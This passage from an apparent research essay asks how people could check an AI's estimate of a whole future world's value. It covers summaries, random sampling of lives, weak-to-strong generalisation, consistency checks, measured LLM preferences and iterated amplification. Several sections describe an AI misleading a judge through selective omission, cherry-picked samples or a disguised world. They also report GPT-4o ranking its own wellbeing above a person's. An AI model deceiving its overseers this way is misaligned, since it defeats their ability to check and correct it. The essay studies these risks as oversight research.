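This is a good argument that some summary exists, but the summary might not help a judge much. The AI might report that World A violates a still-unnamed value that people would adopt after ten thousand years of reflection. The judge would know roughly where the objection came from but would have to accept it on trust. Armstrong himself is very sceptical that anyone will get an AI this trustworthy, and thinks that doing so would probably amount to solving the whole problem of building a friendly AI.

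Commenting on Armstrong's argument, Kaj Sotala distinguishes worlds whose inhabitants suffer from worlds like *Brave New World*, which outsiders might find hellish even though the inhabitants are content. He thinks the worlds with suffering are fairly easy to detect, because one can check for immense amounts of suffering without a full theory of human values. Armstrong replies that this check may be impossible if a superintelligent AI has disguised the world. Sotala accepts that but still thinks checking for suffering is easier than working out human values first.

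John Maxwell asks why Armstrong believes so few things can be described without changing people's values. Armstrong asks him to imagine sitting through a ten-year lecture and coming out with the same values. Sotala suggests the lecture would mostly change what people want as a means to something else. Armstrong answers that people have no basic values on many matters until somebody presents the problem, and that the values they then form often depend on the wording. If he is right, a long enough description of World A partly creates the preferences the judge uses to assess it.

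Another commenter, avturchin, proposes a world that looks normal to any observer but contains a kind of pain far worse than any known, which occurs only in animals and in people who cannot speak or later remember it. Armstrong points out that avturchin's own comment describes this pain. The example shows how much depends on who supplies the description. One true sentence would reveal the pain, but someone who had only inspected the world from outside would not know to include it.

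The commenter Dagon asks whether a summary could work like a mathematical proof, so that the judge wouldn't have to trust the AI. The AI would find a small part of the world's information from which people could see for themselves that the world is hellish. This could work well for showing that a world is bad, since good evidence of one torture camp proves that the world contains one. Showing that a world is good is harder, because no single excerpt can prove that the world has no torture camps.

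### Could a wonderful world look bad however long people studied it?

Some people have the opposite worry, that the best future might be good in ways humans can't comprehend, and that humans might block it by judging it with their present values. In *Alignment Hot Take Advent Calendar*, a series of short daily posts, Steiner (2022) argues that there are no such futures. He thinks that if a future is good, it is good for reasons that make sense to him, though perhaps only after much thought or with the help of tools whose reasoning he can follow. If it still seems bad after that, he thinks it is more likely that something has gone wrong than that the future is good in a way he can't understand.

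Steiner's reason is that ethics differs from physics. The laws of physics could be too complicated for any human mind, because they don't depend on what people think. But he holds that people change their moral views in response to what they live through, rather than by discovering facts that were there all along. On this view, it makes no sense to say that the true ethics might be too complicated for a human mind to contain.

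Some readers objected that Steiner was too confident. One imagined a helper who tries to improve someone's supply of fruit but leaves two wormy apples, because the helper can't tell them from clean ones. Steiner can accept that later knowledge can overturn a verdict in this way, because the helper could learn about worms and would then see the mistake. Another reader imagined a small genetic difference that leads two groups of people to opposite moral views, even after reflection, so that each group's heaven is the other's hell. Each group could still explain its objection, so neither world is indescribable. But the example suggests that V may differ between judges, so a description adequate for one may omit what matters to another.

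Even if Steiner is right, his argument gives little support to a check based on short summaries. He is describing what people would conclude after close inspection and long thought, with good tools. A judge who reads three hundred words about World A has taken only a first glance, and Steiner accepts that a good future may look bad at first glance.

### Who decides what to mention

Even if a good summary is possible, someone has to write it, and in the direct check that is usually the AI whose estimate is being tested. The AI can mislead the judge without writing anything false.

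Suppose one in ten of the worlds being considered contains forced labour, and the description of World A doesn't mention any. If the AI reports forced labour whenever it occurs, the judge can conclude that there is none. If the AI reports it half the time, 5 worlds in 100 contain forced labour that the AI doesn't mention and 90 contain none, so the chance that World A has it is 5/95, or about 5 per cent. If the AI never reports it, the chance stays at 10 per cent. The description is the same in all three cases, so the judge has to know how the AI chooses what to mention in order to interpret it.

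Even an honest AI needs such a rule. As in the story of the hidden genocide, it can't tell what matters to the judge until it has learned much of what the check was meant to establish.

The argument isn't completely circular, though. To write an adequate summary, the AI needs to know which features of a world people care about, but to score the world it also needs to know how those features combine into an overall value. An AI might know that people care about both liberty and long life but be wrong about how many years of life they would give up for liberty. A judge who reads an honest report of both features can correct that error. The judge can't easily correct for a feature the AI doesn't know people care about, because the AI would omit it from both the summary and the score, and the two would still agree.

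The judge can ask about something the description doesn't mention, such as forced labour, but only if the judge thinks of it. Features can also matter in combination. A festival that everybody attends is pleasant unless the police punish people who stay at home. If the AI leaves out the police because they rarely do anything, it makes the festival seem better than it is.

### When the AI and the judge use different concepts

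A list of features also assumes that the AI and the judge divide up the world in the same way. Human values depend on latent variables, which people infer but don't observe, and these may not match anything in the AI's model. Wentworth's pointers problem is to find which variables in the world, or in another model of it, correspond to the ones in a person's head. He is hopeful about concepts like "tree". Trees form a pattern that recurs in many places, and you can learn about other trees by examining one, so even an alien with a very different model of the world would have reason to notice them. However, a concept like "perpetual motion machine" probably doesn't correspond to anything.

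An AI describing World A may therefore give a false description if it uses the judge's model of the world. If it uses its own, more accurate model, the description may contain none of the things the judge's values are about.

The reviewer who said that people are learners also sketched a formal answer. Let s be a detailed state of the world according to the best available theory. A map ι takes each detailed state to a coarser state that the person can understand, and is consistent with how both change over time. The person's values are a function r of the coarser states, so the value of s is r(ι(s)). Each theory the person might come to believe has its own map, which is how someone can learn quantum physics and still care about the same things as before.

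If such a map exists, the AI can give a perfect summary by reporting ι(s). Value depends on nothing else, so the remaining error is zero. This works only if the map is right. If the AI counts people whom a drug keeps cheerful as "happy", the judge will read that the people of World A are happy, and nothing in the description will reveal the mistake.

### Options that fit no human concept

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, a chapter due out in 2026, Vincent Conitzer doubts that any such translation would work for an AI far more intelligent than people. He thinks such an AI would probably have options nobody could have dreamed of, and that human concepts would fit them awkwardly at best. No human can give an example of such an option, so Conitzer uses an analogy. He imagines that ants have somehow aligned humans with ant interests, as ants understand them, and writes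 seven short memoirs from the humans' point of view.

In one memoir, the humans enjoy killing anteaters near the colonies, so they breed anteaters on farms that cover much of the land. The ants would hate this, but they can't understand what an anteater farm is. In another, the humans may only give the ants information. They learn to tell the ants where food and predators are, but they can't explain infectious disease, and the ants are helpless against a fungus. In a third, the humans may act, but only in ways that ants could recognise. They lead infected ants away from the colony, but they aren't allowed to use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse.

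The last memoir comes from an engineer who works under a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences. The Council has given up asking the ants and now tries to work out what they would want if they understood what humans understand. It has decided that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light to watch other colonies develop quickly. Conitzer isn't sure there is any fact about what ants would want, since an ant that could understand the offer would have to be a different sort of creature.

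These stories are not equally troubling for a judge of whole worlds. The ants can't understand the fungus or the farms, but the harm in both cases is dead ants, which is something the ants in the story care about. A description of a complete world can report the deaths and leave out the cause. Similarly, a judge who couldn't follow any of World A's technology could still learn that people there die young. The spaceship is a harder case because the outcome itself fits none of the ants' concepts. The difficulty there is that V may have no definite value for the ants at all, which is a different problem from value varying among worlds with the same description.

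Conitzer considers the reply that AI may not get much further than people have, so people could still usefully weigh in on decisions, given enough effort and help. He finds one version of this fairly plausible, since language and culture keep extending what humans can understand. But he sees no reason to be confident that humans can grasp everything important, and points out that people still have little intuitive understanding of quantum physics after a century. That example is weak support for his doubt, because people can judge results soundly without understanding what produced them. Patients, for instance, can judge whether a medical scan helped them without understanding the physics behind the scanner.

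He also assumes that human brains stay roughly as they are and that people get help from AI only through ordinary communication. He therefore leaves open whether people with enhanced minds could acquire the missing concepts.

### How faithful AI summaries are

Researchers can compare AI summaries of books, debates and scientific papers with the originals, which nobody can do for a summary of World A. These comparisons show what kinds of error to expect from systems that are not trying to deceive anyone.

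A common error in summaries is to drop the limits on a claim. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared chatbot summaries of research with human-written ones. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the chatbot summaries, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones. According to Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, the analysis covered 4,900 summaries, and asking a chatbot to be accurate made it twice as likely to overgeneralise as asking for a simple summary. A similar error in a description of World A could turn "people in most countries can leave their jobs" into "people can leave their jobs", which would leave out 200 million forced labourers.

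More recent models still make substantive mistakes. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, tested five of them, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on Chinese fiction, science writing, news, recorded talks and European Union law. Annotators ranked one human summary and five AI summaries of each item without knowing which was which. They ranked the human summary above any given model's 66 to 90 per cent of the time. On five-point scales, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness, but the GPT and Claude summaries scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher for coherence.

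Several earlier studies had found that people preferred AI summaries. Liu and colleagues think this happened partly because the studies asked for a single overall preference, which lets smooth writing make up for missing content. Later models may do better than the ones they tested, but their results are a problem for a judge of possible worlds, because a fluent description is likely to leave the judge feeling well informed even when content is missing. They also list errors that remain hard to detect, such as altered quantities, reversed causes and events in the wrong order. These errors are common in claims that require reasoning or synthesis, and a short account of ten billion lives would consist almost entirely of such claims.

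Summarising what many people say is the closest thing to summarising a population. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers collected 3,000 written opinions on ten public questions and had 18 language models summarise them. Quality rose as a model received more opinions, up to about 100, and then levelled off. In a further test with 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, the summaries represented people less well if they thought their own view was unusual. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between them and everyone else reached 0.08 for a question about tariffs and was about 0.02 for an open question about how AI changes people's lives. When software picked out the unusual opinions instead, the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. Randomly chosen groups of the same size showed gaps of only 0.001 to 0.002, so the effect doesn't come merely from comparing a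 small group with a large one.

These gaps are small, and the model that produced the scores, which was trained on human ratings, agrees only moderately with individual people (a correlation of about 0.48). Their direction still matters for a check on whole worlds, because the worst things in a world often happen to a minority. If a summariser favours typical views among 1,000 people, there is no obvious reason to expect it to do better with ten billion. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) also warns that a summary may under-represent some speakers because of when they spoke, although the deliberation study found no notable effect of order.

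Citations help with part of the problem. *sui-1* (Droste, Harries and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that attaches a reference to each claim in a summary, so that a reader can trace the claim to a sentence in the source. The model can process texts of more than two million tokens (words or pieces of words) in stages. A judge could use such a tool to spot-check the claims in a description of World A, but the source would be the AI's own account of that world, and the citations wouldn't show what the summary had left out.

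Omissions are harder to catch because they leave nothing in the summary to inspect. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tests for them by changing one fact in the source and measuring whether the summary depends on it. The paper tries this on 80 matched pairs of summaries, in which one covers the chosen fact and the other omits it. After correction for changes that only altered the wording, the method's score for telling the two apart was between 0.59 and 0.62, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even a perfect version could confirm that a description of World A omits forced labour only if somebody had already thought to check for it.

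## Judging a world from random samples and small test cases

Whoever writes a summary of World A chooses what to mention, and the judge can't see what they left out. Random sampling removes that choice. The judge draws a few thousand inhabitants at random, reads an account of each one's life, rates it, and averages the ratings. If the draw is fair, forced labourers will make up about the same share of the sample as of the world's population, even if nobody thought to ask about forced labour.

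### The impartial observer

In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi gave an ethical argument for caring about this average. He imagined an impartial observer who must choose between two societies without knowing who they will be in either, with an equal chance of being each member. The observer will have that member's tastes as well as their circumstances, so an observer who dislikes football has no reason to avoid a society of football fans. If a society has N members and the life of member i is worth uᵢ, the observer's prospects in it are worth (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_N)/N, which is the average. Harsanyi concluded that impartial people should rank societies by this average. A judge who reads a randomly drawn life reads one of the lives the observer might get.

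The values come from choices between gambles. The best life in any of the worlds being compared is rated 1 and the worst is rated 0. A judge rates a life at 0.6 if they would be equally content to live it or to take a 60 per cent chance of the best life and a 40 per cent chance of the worst. Each rating concerns a single life, so the judge never has to respond to a large number, which people do badly.

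The philosopher John Rawls similarly imagined people choosing the principles of their society behind a "veil of ignorance" about their own place in it. But he denied that they should assume an equal chance of being anyone, and argued that they would guard against ending up in the worst position, so on his view average welfare is the wrong thing to estimate. Harsanyi's observer is also certain to exist, so his argument doesn't settle how to compare worlds with different numbers of people. A judge who cares about total welfare can at least multiply the sample average by the number of inhabitants.

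### How many lives to read

A result that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 gives the number of lives the judge needs. Suppose the judge draws n lives independently and rates each between 0 and 1. The probability that the sample average differs from the true average by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²). The judge wants this to be no larger than some small probability δ. Setting 2e^(−2nε²) = δ, dividing by 2 and taking logarithms gives −2nε² = ln(δ/2), and therefore

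n = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²)

For an error of 0.01 at 95 per cent confidence, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05. The required sample is ln 40 (about 3.689) divided by 0.0002, or 18,445 lives. The population doesn't appear in the formula, so the same sample would be enough for ten trillion people. At ten minutes a life, reading the sample takes about 3,070 hours, or a year and a half of forty-hour weeks. Following everyone in World A would take 125 million lifetimes.

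Ranking two worlds can take less work. Suppose the true averages are 0.71 for World A and 0.64 for World B. If each sample average is within 0.035 of the truth, the worlds can't be ranked in the wrong order. If we allow a 2.5 per cent chance that each sample average misses that margin, the formula requires 1,789 lives from each world, or about 600 hours of reading altogether. Hoeffding's bound also covers the worst case, in which half the lives rate 0 and half rate 1, so fewer lives can be enough when ratings vary less. If ratings have a standard deviation of 0.2, the usual approximation gives an error of 0.01 with about 1,540 lives.

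The choice of scale can further increase the number of lives needed. Suppose the worst life is one of unending torture, and the judge would refuse to exchange a mediocre life for a gamble with a 99 per cent chance of the best life and a 1 per cent chance of the torture. By the definition of the ratings, the mediocre life is then worth more than 0.99. All lives between mediocre and superb fall in the top hundredth of the scale, which is no wider than the margin of error. Cutting the error to 0.001 takes a hundred times as many lives, about 1.84 million.

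### Harms too rare to find

If a share p of the inhabitants suffer some harm, a random sample of n lives misses all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If the harm affects one million of World A's ten billion people, p is 0.0001, and a sample of 18,445 lives misses every victim about 16 per cent of the time. If it affects 10,000 people, a sample of that size misses them all about 98 per cent of the time. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one victim, the judge needs to read about 3/p lives. That is 30,000 lives in the first case and 3 million in the second, which would take half a million hours to read.

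By Harsanyi's standard this hardly counts as an error. Even if the harm takes each of the million victims from 1 to 0, the average falls by only 0.0001, a hundredth of the margin the judge accepted. So a judge could estimate the average as accurately as planned and still be unable to tell apart two worlds that differ only in Wentworth's quiet genocide.

Most large harms also affect people other than the victims, which makes them easier to detect in a random sample of lives. Suppose a million people are murdered, and each has ten surviving close friends or relatives whom no other victim shares. Then ten million other lives contain the loss, and the chance that 18,445 random accounts all miss it is about one in a hundred million. That chance is higher if the killer wipes out whole communities, because far fewer friends and relatives survive.

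The judge can also sample each part of the world separately. Suppose World A has 200 countries and the judge reads 29 randomly chosen lives from each, 5,800 in all. In any country where a tenth of the people suffer the harm, the judge has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one victim. This would probably expose a genocide in a small, obscure country with less than a third of the reading. To estimate the world's average from such a sample, the judge has to weight each country by its population. The method depends on somebody dividing up the world so that the victims are concentrated in one part. If a million victims are scattered evenly across the world, a sample of 5,800 lives will include one of them less than half the time.

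### What no single life contains

Some things people value are properties of a society and can't be found by reading about its members one by one. A world where every life rates 0.5 has the same average as a world where half rate 0 and half rate 1. A judge who looks at the spread of the ratings will notice the difference, so a sample carries some information about equality. It carries less about who has power over whom, because a servant and a master might both lead lives that rate 0.7.

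A random sample of lives can miss restrictions on liberty, because liberty depends partly on things that don't happen. Thousands of people could describe how much they enjoy a festival that nearly everybody attends without revealing that police punish absence, unless the sample happens to include someone who stayed away. Samples can also miss historical losses and wrongs. The last speakers of a language may each live well, and accounts of their lives won't capture the loss of the language. A year of prosperous lives won't show whether the inhabitants took their land from somebody else, or whether the prosperity can last another decade.

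The judge could ask for laws, archives and forecasts as well as lives. But random sampling needs a list of equal units, and there is no obvious way to draw a random piece of a constitution. Somebody would have to choose what to include, as they do when writing a summary.

### Honest draws and honest accounts

Everything so far assumes that the lives are drawn at random. Suppose 5 per cent of lives in World A rate 0 and the rest rate 0.8, so the true average is 0.76. If the AI chooses which lives the judge reads and leaves out those rated 0 without saying so, the judge's estimate will be 0.80, and reading more lives will make the judge more confident in that wrong figure.

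One protection is for the AI to number all the lives and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the list, a short code that would change if anyone altered an entry. The judge then generates random numbers and asks to see the lives with those numbers. The AI can't swap a bad life for a better one after seeing the numbers. But the fingerprint wouldn't show whether the AI had already falsified entries or left out people, or animals, if their lives count.

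Even an honest AI may have no list of individual lives to sample from. Economists forecast employment without working out what will happen to each worker, and an AI might predict World A in the same way, from totals and trends. If asked for life number 4,118,902,377, it would have to invent a biography that fitted those totals. The judge's average would then largely reproduce the AI's own assumptions. This is a separate problem from getting a model to report truthfully, because the AI may have made no prediction about that individual.

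A ten-minute account of a year of someone's life is also a summary, because a judge who takes in ten bits per second gets about 6,000 bits from it. However, one person's year should be far easier to summarise than a world's.

### From villages to worlds

People could also test the AI on cases small enough to judge, such as a year in a household or a village, and then trust its scores for whole worlds. Suppose the AI agrees with careful judges on all 3,000 of a random sample of pairs of villages. We could then be 95 per cent confident that it would disagree with them on fewer than one in a thousand further pairs drawn in the same way. This bound wouldn't cover the AI's score for World A, because World A isn't drawn from the villages.

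Two AIs can agree about every small case and still disagree about large ones. Suppose one AI scores a population of N people with average welfare w as N × w, while the other counts only the first million people and scores it as w × min(N, 1,000,000). No test on villages or cities of up to a million people can distinguish them. But if they have to choose between a trillion people at a welfare of 1 and ten billion people at 50, the first AI prefers the trillion (1,000 billion to 500 billion) and the second prefers the ten billion (50 million to 1 million). Philosophers argue about this choice, so the small cases leave open a question on which people would most want to check the AI.

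Logic alone therefore can't justify the step from small cases to large ones. Trained AI systems might still tend to generalize correctly, and researchers have tested whether they do.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

One hope is that a capable AI can learn the right lesson from a teacher who makes mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using a weak model in place of the human. They trained a model of roughly GPT-2's ability on correct answers, then had it label new questions, some of them wrongly. They trained GPT-4 on those labels and, separately, on correct answers for comparison. For example, if the weak model gets 60 per cent right, GPT-4 trained on its labels gets 75 per cent, and GPT-4 trained on correct answers gets 90 per cent, then GPT-4 trained on the weak model's labels has recovered half the gap between 60 and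 90.

On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half. It recovered nearly 80 per cent when the training also encouraged confident predictions, which lets it disagree with its teacher. But the results were particularly poor for ChatGPT's reward modelling, where the task is to predict which answers people prefer. Of the tasks in the experiment, that is arguably the closest to estimating the value of a world.

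Burns and colleagues point out two ways in which their set-up may be too easy. GPT-4 had already read a lot of text by people who could do these tasks, so the weak labels only had to bring out what it had already learned. And a future AI will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, including their errors, whereas GPT-4 may not have already known how to predict the small model's errors. This second difference matters a lot for judging whole worlds, because judges who never see unreported mass graves make the same mistake every time, and training on their verdicts would reward an AI that can predict them for repeating that mistake.

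*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) considers how a teacher who is right 70 per cent of the time could raise a student's accuracy from 60 per cent to 75. It suggests this is possible because the two know different things. If so, a student gains little from a teacher with the same blind spots.

More recent methods try to keep bad labels out of training. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a network to predict, from the teacher's internal activity, whether each of its labels is correct, and the student then learns only from labels predicted to be correct. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trains a classifier to predict whether the strong model can already answer a question correctly. A classifier trained on one set of science questions also worked, to a degree, on reading comprehension, common sense and mathematics. But training a network to recognise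 correct answers requires some that are known to be correct. Nobody can supply these for whole worlds, so the network would have to learn from small cases too. *Trust Functions* warns that errors in weak labels often grow when new cases differ from the ones used in training.

A person who can't rank two worlds may still be able to find a fault in the account of one. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) reports that a weak model can help a strong one in this way. The strong model learned from the weak model's criticism of its attempts and improved on reasoning and alignment benchmarks, even though the weak model didn't have to solve or judge the whole task.

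### Learning from easier cases

The test on villages is closer to what researchers call easy-to-hard generalisation, where people can label easy cases reliably but can't label hard ones. Two teams reported encouraging results in 2024. According to *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), Peter Hase's team found that models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. Zhiqing Sun's team found that a language model trained on easy problems might not manage harder ones, but a reward model could.

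Kordi and colleagues got less encouraging results with a finer measure of difficulty. They estimated the difficulty of each question in six datasets from which of thousands of language models had answered it correctly. They then sorted each dataset into ten levels, trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the other nine. The models improved less on levels further from the one they had trained on, and sometimes did worse than before training. The experiments used seven models with up to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading ones, and every question had a definite answer. They also didn't test reward models, so Sun's result may still hold.

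Kordi and colleagues also found that people are poor judges of which questions are hard for a language model. Signs such as a question's school grade and length mostly had little or no correlation with how hard it was for the models. A set of villages that seems to people to progress smoothly from simple to complicated may not do so for the AI.

It also matters whether the hard case is a bigger version of the easy one or a different sort of problem. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that, with nearly every training method, models trained only on short problems improved on longer ones of the same form. They barely improved when the same procedures appeared in another form, and some got worse. World A has ten billion people instead of a village's few hundred, but it also has wars, currencies and treaties, which no village has.

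A code-checking experiment suggests that training on simple cases carries over to harder ones only when the instructions state the rules. In *MetaLint* (2025), a model trained to find breaches of simple programming rules could also find breaches of harder rules when its instructions spelled them out. When the researchers trained the same model on the same 50,000 examples, but replaced each rule with a general request to find problems, it scored zero on the harder rules. The strict scoring may account for some of that, since the model had to identify the right kind of breach without being told what the kinds were. But "how good is this world?" is much more like the general request than like a rule, and people who could write out the rules for a good world would have less need of the AI's estimate.

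### Checking for contradictions

Some errors can be found even when nobody knows the right answer. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) describes a general method for finding them. A person chooses questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, then looks for cases where the AI's answers violate that relation. In each such case, at least one of the answers is wrong. The paper applies this method to chess programs that evaluate positions better than any human can and to models that forecast future events.

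A value estimate should satisfy several such relations. One is transitivity: if the AI prefers World A to World B and World B to World C, it should prefer A to C. An AI that gives each world a number passes this test automatically, because numbers are already in order, so the test is informative only when the AI compares worlds in pairs. The AI should also give the same score to differently worded descriptions of the same world. And if two worlds differ only in that someone in the second has an extra hour of toothache, the second should score lower.

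The judge can run the toothache test on a world of any size without understanding the rest of it, since everything else stays the same. The test relies on a moral assumption, though a weak one. In a stronger version, adding people whose lives are pure suffering must lower the score. An AI that scores worlds by average welfare would fail this version whenever the added people suffered less than the average person already there. Some judges would agree with the AI's score rather than the test, since Caviola's participants also often preferred the higher average.

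An AI can pass all these tests and still have terrible values. One AI might score worlds only by how little suffering they contain. Its preferences are transitive, rewording doesn't affect them, and adding a toothache always lowers the score, yet it ranks a lifeless planet above every world with people in it. Another AI might give suffering in one country a tenth of the weight it gives suffering elsewhere. It also passes, because more suffering in any country still lowers the score. To detect this error, a person has to compare harms to different people, which requires a view about how to weigh them against each other.

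### What language models appear to prefer

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made the most ambitious attempt to measure an AI's preferences in this way, in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 outcomes, mostly a sentence or less, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They then asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer as a state of the world, allowing only "A" or "B". They asked each question twenty times, ten in each order, because some models tend to pick whichever option comes first.

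To turn the choices into scores, they gave each outcome o an average utility μ(o) and a variance σ²(o), and assumed that a model picks x over y with probability

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y))/√(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This resembles the formula for training a reward model, except that each outcome also has its own amount of noise. They fitted the utilities to about 9,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs and used them to predict choices in pairs they had held back.

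The predictions were right 92.0 per cent of the time for GPT-4o, then a leading model, compared with 50.3 per cent for random answers. The largest models' rankings were almost always transitive, with fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples forming a circle (x above y, y above z and z above x). GPT-4o's ranking also stayed much the same when the researchers translated the questions into other languages, changed the punctuation or renamed the options.

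The researchers asked the models to compare different numbers of lives saved in different countries. They found that the utility of saving N people closely followed a ln(N) + b, with separate values of a and b for each country. Setting the curves for two countries equal gives an exchange rate between lives in each. By this measure, GPT-4o valued one life in Japan as much as roughly ten in the United States. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

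The shape of the curve is troubling even within one country. Each doubling of the number of lives adds the same utility, so going from 10 lives to 20 counts as much as going from 10 million to 20 million. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models come closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes. A model that did this exactly, with a logarithmic curve, would assign the same utility to saving 1,000 people for certain as to a coin toss that saves either one person or a million, even though the coin toss saves about 500,000 people on average. This valuation is logically consistent, but most people would think it badly wrong.

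In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that the questions produced the unequal values. They asked GPT-4o about saving lives in the same 11 countries, but with a five-point scale that had "No preference" in the middle. GPT-4o chose the middle option for every pair of countries. When they removed that option, a hierarchy of countries reappeared.

This result weakens the claim that GPT-4o has a deep bias, but doesn't show that the bias was an illusion. A truly indifferent model could pick at random or always pick "A", and neither habit would leave a hierarchy once the experimenters had averaged over both orders. Something therefore skews GPT-4o's answers when it has to choose, and its neutral answer may just be what it has learned is acceptable. Mazeika and colleagues had noted that it may deny such preferences if asked outright. Ranking World A against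 World B is a forced choice, so a skew that appears only when the model has to choose could still decide the result.

Khan and colleagues also found that small changes in a survey's format often moved the answers of five leading models by more than the typical difference between countries. GPT-4o's overall ranking can still be stable, because a list that runs from kayaks to asteroid strikes will keep roughly the same order no matter how many close comparisons flip. Two outcomes with scores of 0.71 and 0.64 may well be close enough to flip.

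Models may also not act on the preferences they report. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the forced choices with seven newer models and again found orderly rankings, which predicted 94.4 per cent of held-back choices on average. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition whose sponsor would fund some outcome if the model's entry won. Entries written for an outcome that the model ranked high beat entries for one it ranked low only 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to do well produced the better entry 76.8 per cent of the time. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) similarly reports that preferences inferred from models' choices under uncertainty describe their actions much better than the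 preferences they state. These gaps may not arise in an AI built to steer by an explicit score, but what a chatbot says it prefers may have little to do with what it does.

The orderly rankings also show only which outcome is better, not by how much. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested the amounts by having language models estimate what a person would pay for various items. If the person would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, an extra $10 should make them indifferent to swapping the first for the second. The models' answers departed from this kind of arithmetic, and Ford and colleagues conclude that no single utility function can faithfully summarise them. An AI with the same fault could rank blindness as worse than deafness every time, as most judges would, and still give contradictory answers about whether 5 million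 people being blind is worse than 20 million being deaf.

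## Splitting the question among many judges

A random sample of 18,445 lives will usually miss a harm that affects 10,000 people in ten billion. Many judges together could read about every life in World A, but somebody would then have to turn billions of reactions into one verdict. One way to do this is decomposition, in which judges split a question into smaller ones, answer those and combine the answers.

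Suppose a judge has to say whether World A is better than World B. The judge can't answer directly, so they ask narrower questions, such as which world has less violence and which gives people more say over their own lives. Each question goes to another judge, who can split it again. The splitting stops when a question is small enough for one person to answer from a few pages, for example whether the police in one town mistreat prisoners. Each judge combines the answers they receive and passes a single answer back to whoever asked the question. The first judge's verdict therefore draws on far more information than they have read.

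### Humans consulting HCH

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes an idealised version of this process in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018). He imagines a person, Hugh, with a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine to help him. Hugh is therefore consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano calls the process HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". He thought it was the best precise definition available of a person's enlightened judgement, though he said it had plenty of problems.

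The definition is circular, and a commenter points out that many different machines might satisfy it, some of them strange. For instance, if Hugh passed on each question unchanged and repeated whatever came back, any set of answers would fit the definition. Limiting the number of layers avoids this problem. Let HCH₀(Q) be Hugh's answer to question Q without help, and let HCHₙ₊₁(Q) be his answer when he can ask HCHₙ questions. Every answer then ultimately depends on what Hugh would say without help.

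Demski treats HCH as an abstract account of what amplified judgement is, and a training method called iterated amplification as the concrete way to achieve it.

Because all the judges in HCH are copies of Hugh, they weigh harms in the same way. A tree of real people would lack this consistency. If two judges disagreed about how bad deafness is compared with blindness, the verdict on a country could depend on which of them handled it. But every copy of Hugh also starts with the same gaps in his knowledge. A copy with a narrow question might have time to fill one of these gaps, but only if he notices it.

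### Training a model to do the judges' work

Nobody can hire billions of copies of Hugh, so Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, propose training a model X to take their place. Their method, iterated amplification, works roughly as follows:

1. Start with a model X that answers questions at random.
2. Give a person H a question. H asks X several sub-questions, reads its answers and then answers the original question.
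3. Train a second model, H′, to imitate H's choice of sub-questions and H's way of combining the answers.
4. Let H′ and X answer many more questions together in the same way.
5. Train X to give those answers directly, without asking sub-questions.
6. Repeat from step 2 with the improved X.

At first the model X is no help, and the person H can answer only simple questions. X learns to copy those answers. H can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into simple ones for X, and X learns to copy the harder answers too. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critical post on LessWrong, writes this loop as A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n])), where A[n] is the current assistant. Amplifying means letting H work with many copies of A[n], and distilling means training a faster model to do the same job. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) adds a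 safeguard in which H uses the model's help to inspect the model as it changes during training.

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five toy problems. In one, a function assigns −1, 0 or 1 to each string of six binary digits, and X has to add up the values of all strings that fit a pattern such as 0??1??, where a question mark stands for either digit. To split the question, H replaces the first question mark with 0 and then with 1, asks for both sums and adds them. A hand-written program played the part of H. X learned all five tasks almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. X needed tens of thousands of examples of splitting, while the other model needed tens of millions of correct answers.

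The program that split the questions never processed the whole function, just as no judge could examine the whole of World A. If a world's value is the sum of its inhabitants' welfare, judges could add it up in the same way. But that is the easiest case for decomposition, because a sum splits perfectly into smaller sums. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't show whether people can split interesting questions about the real world.

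Recursive reward modelling uses the same idea to train evaluators. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes a version in which people first train an agent A₁ on a task simple enough for them to judge. A₁ then helps them judge the work of A₂ on a harder task, A₂ helps with A₃, and so on. To train an agent to write a fantasy novel, for example, people would use other agents to summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. For World A, the first agents might assess single towns, and later ones could use those assessments to judge countries.

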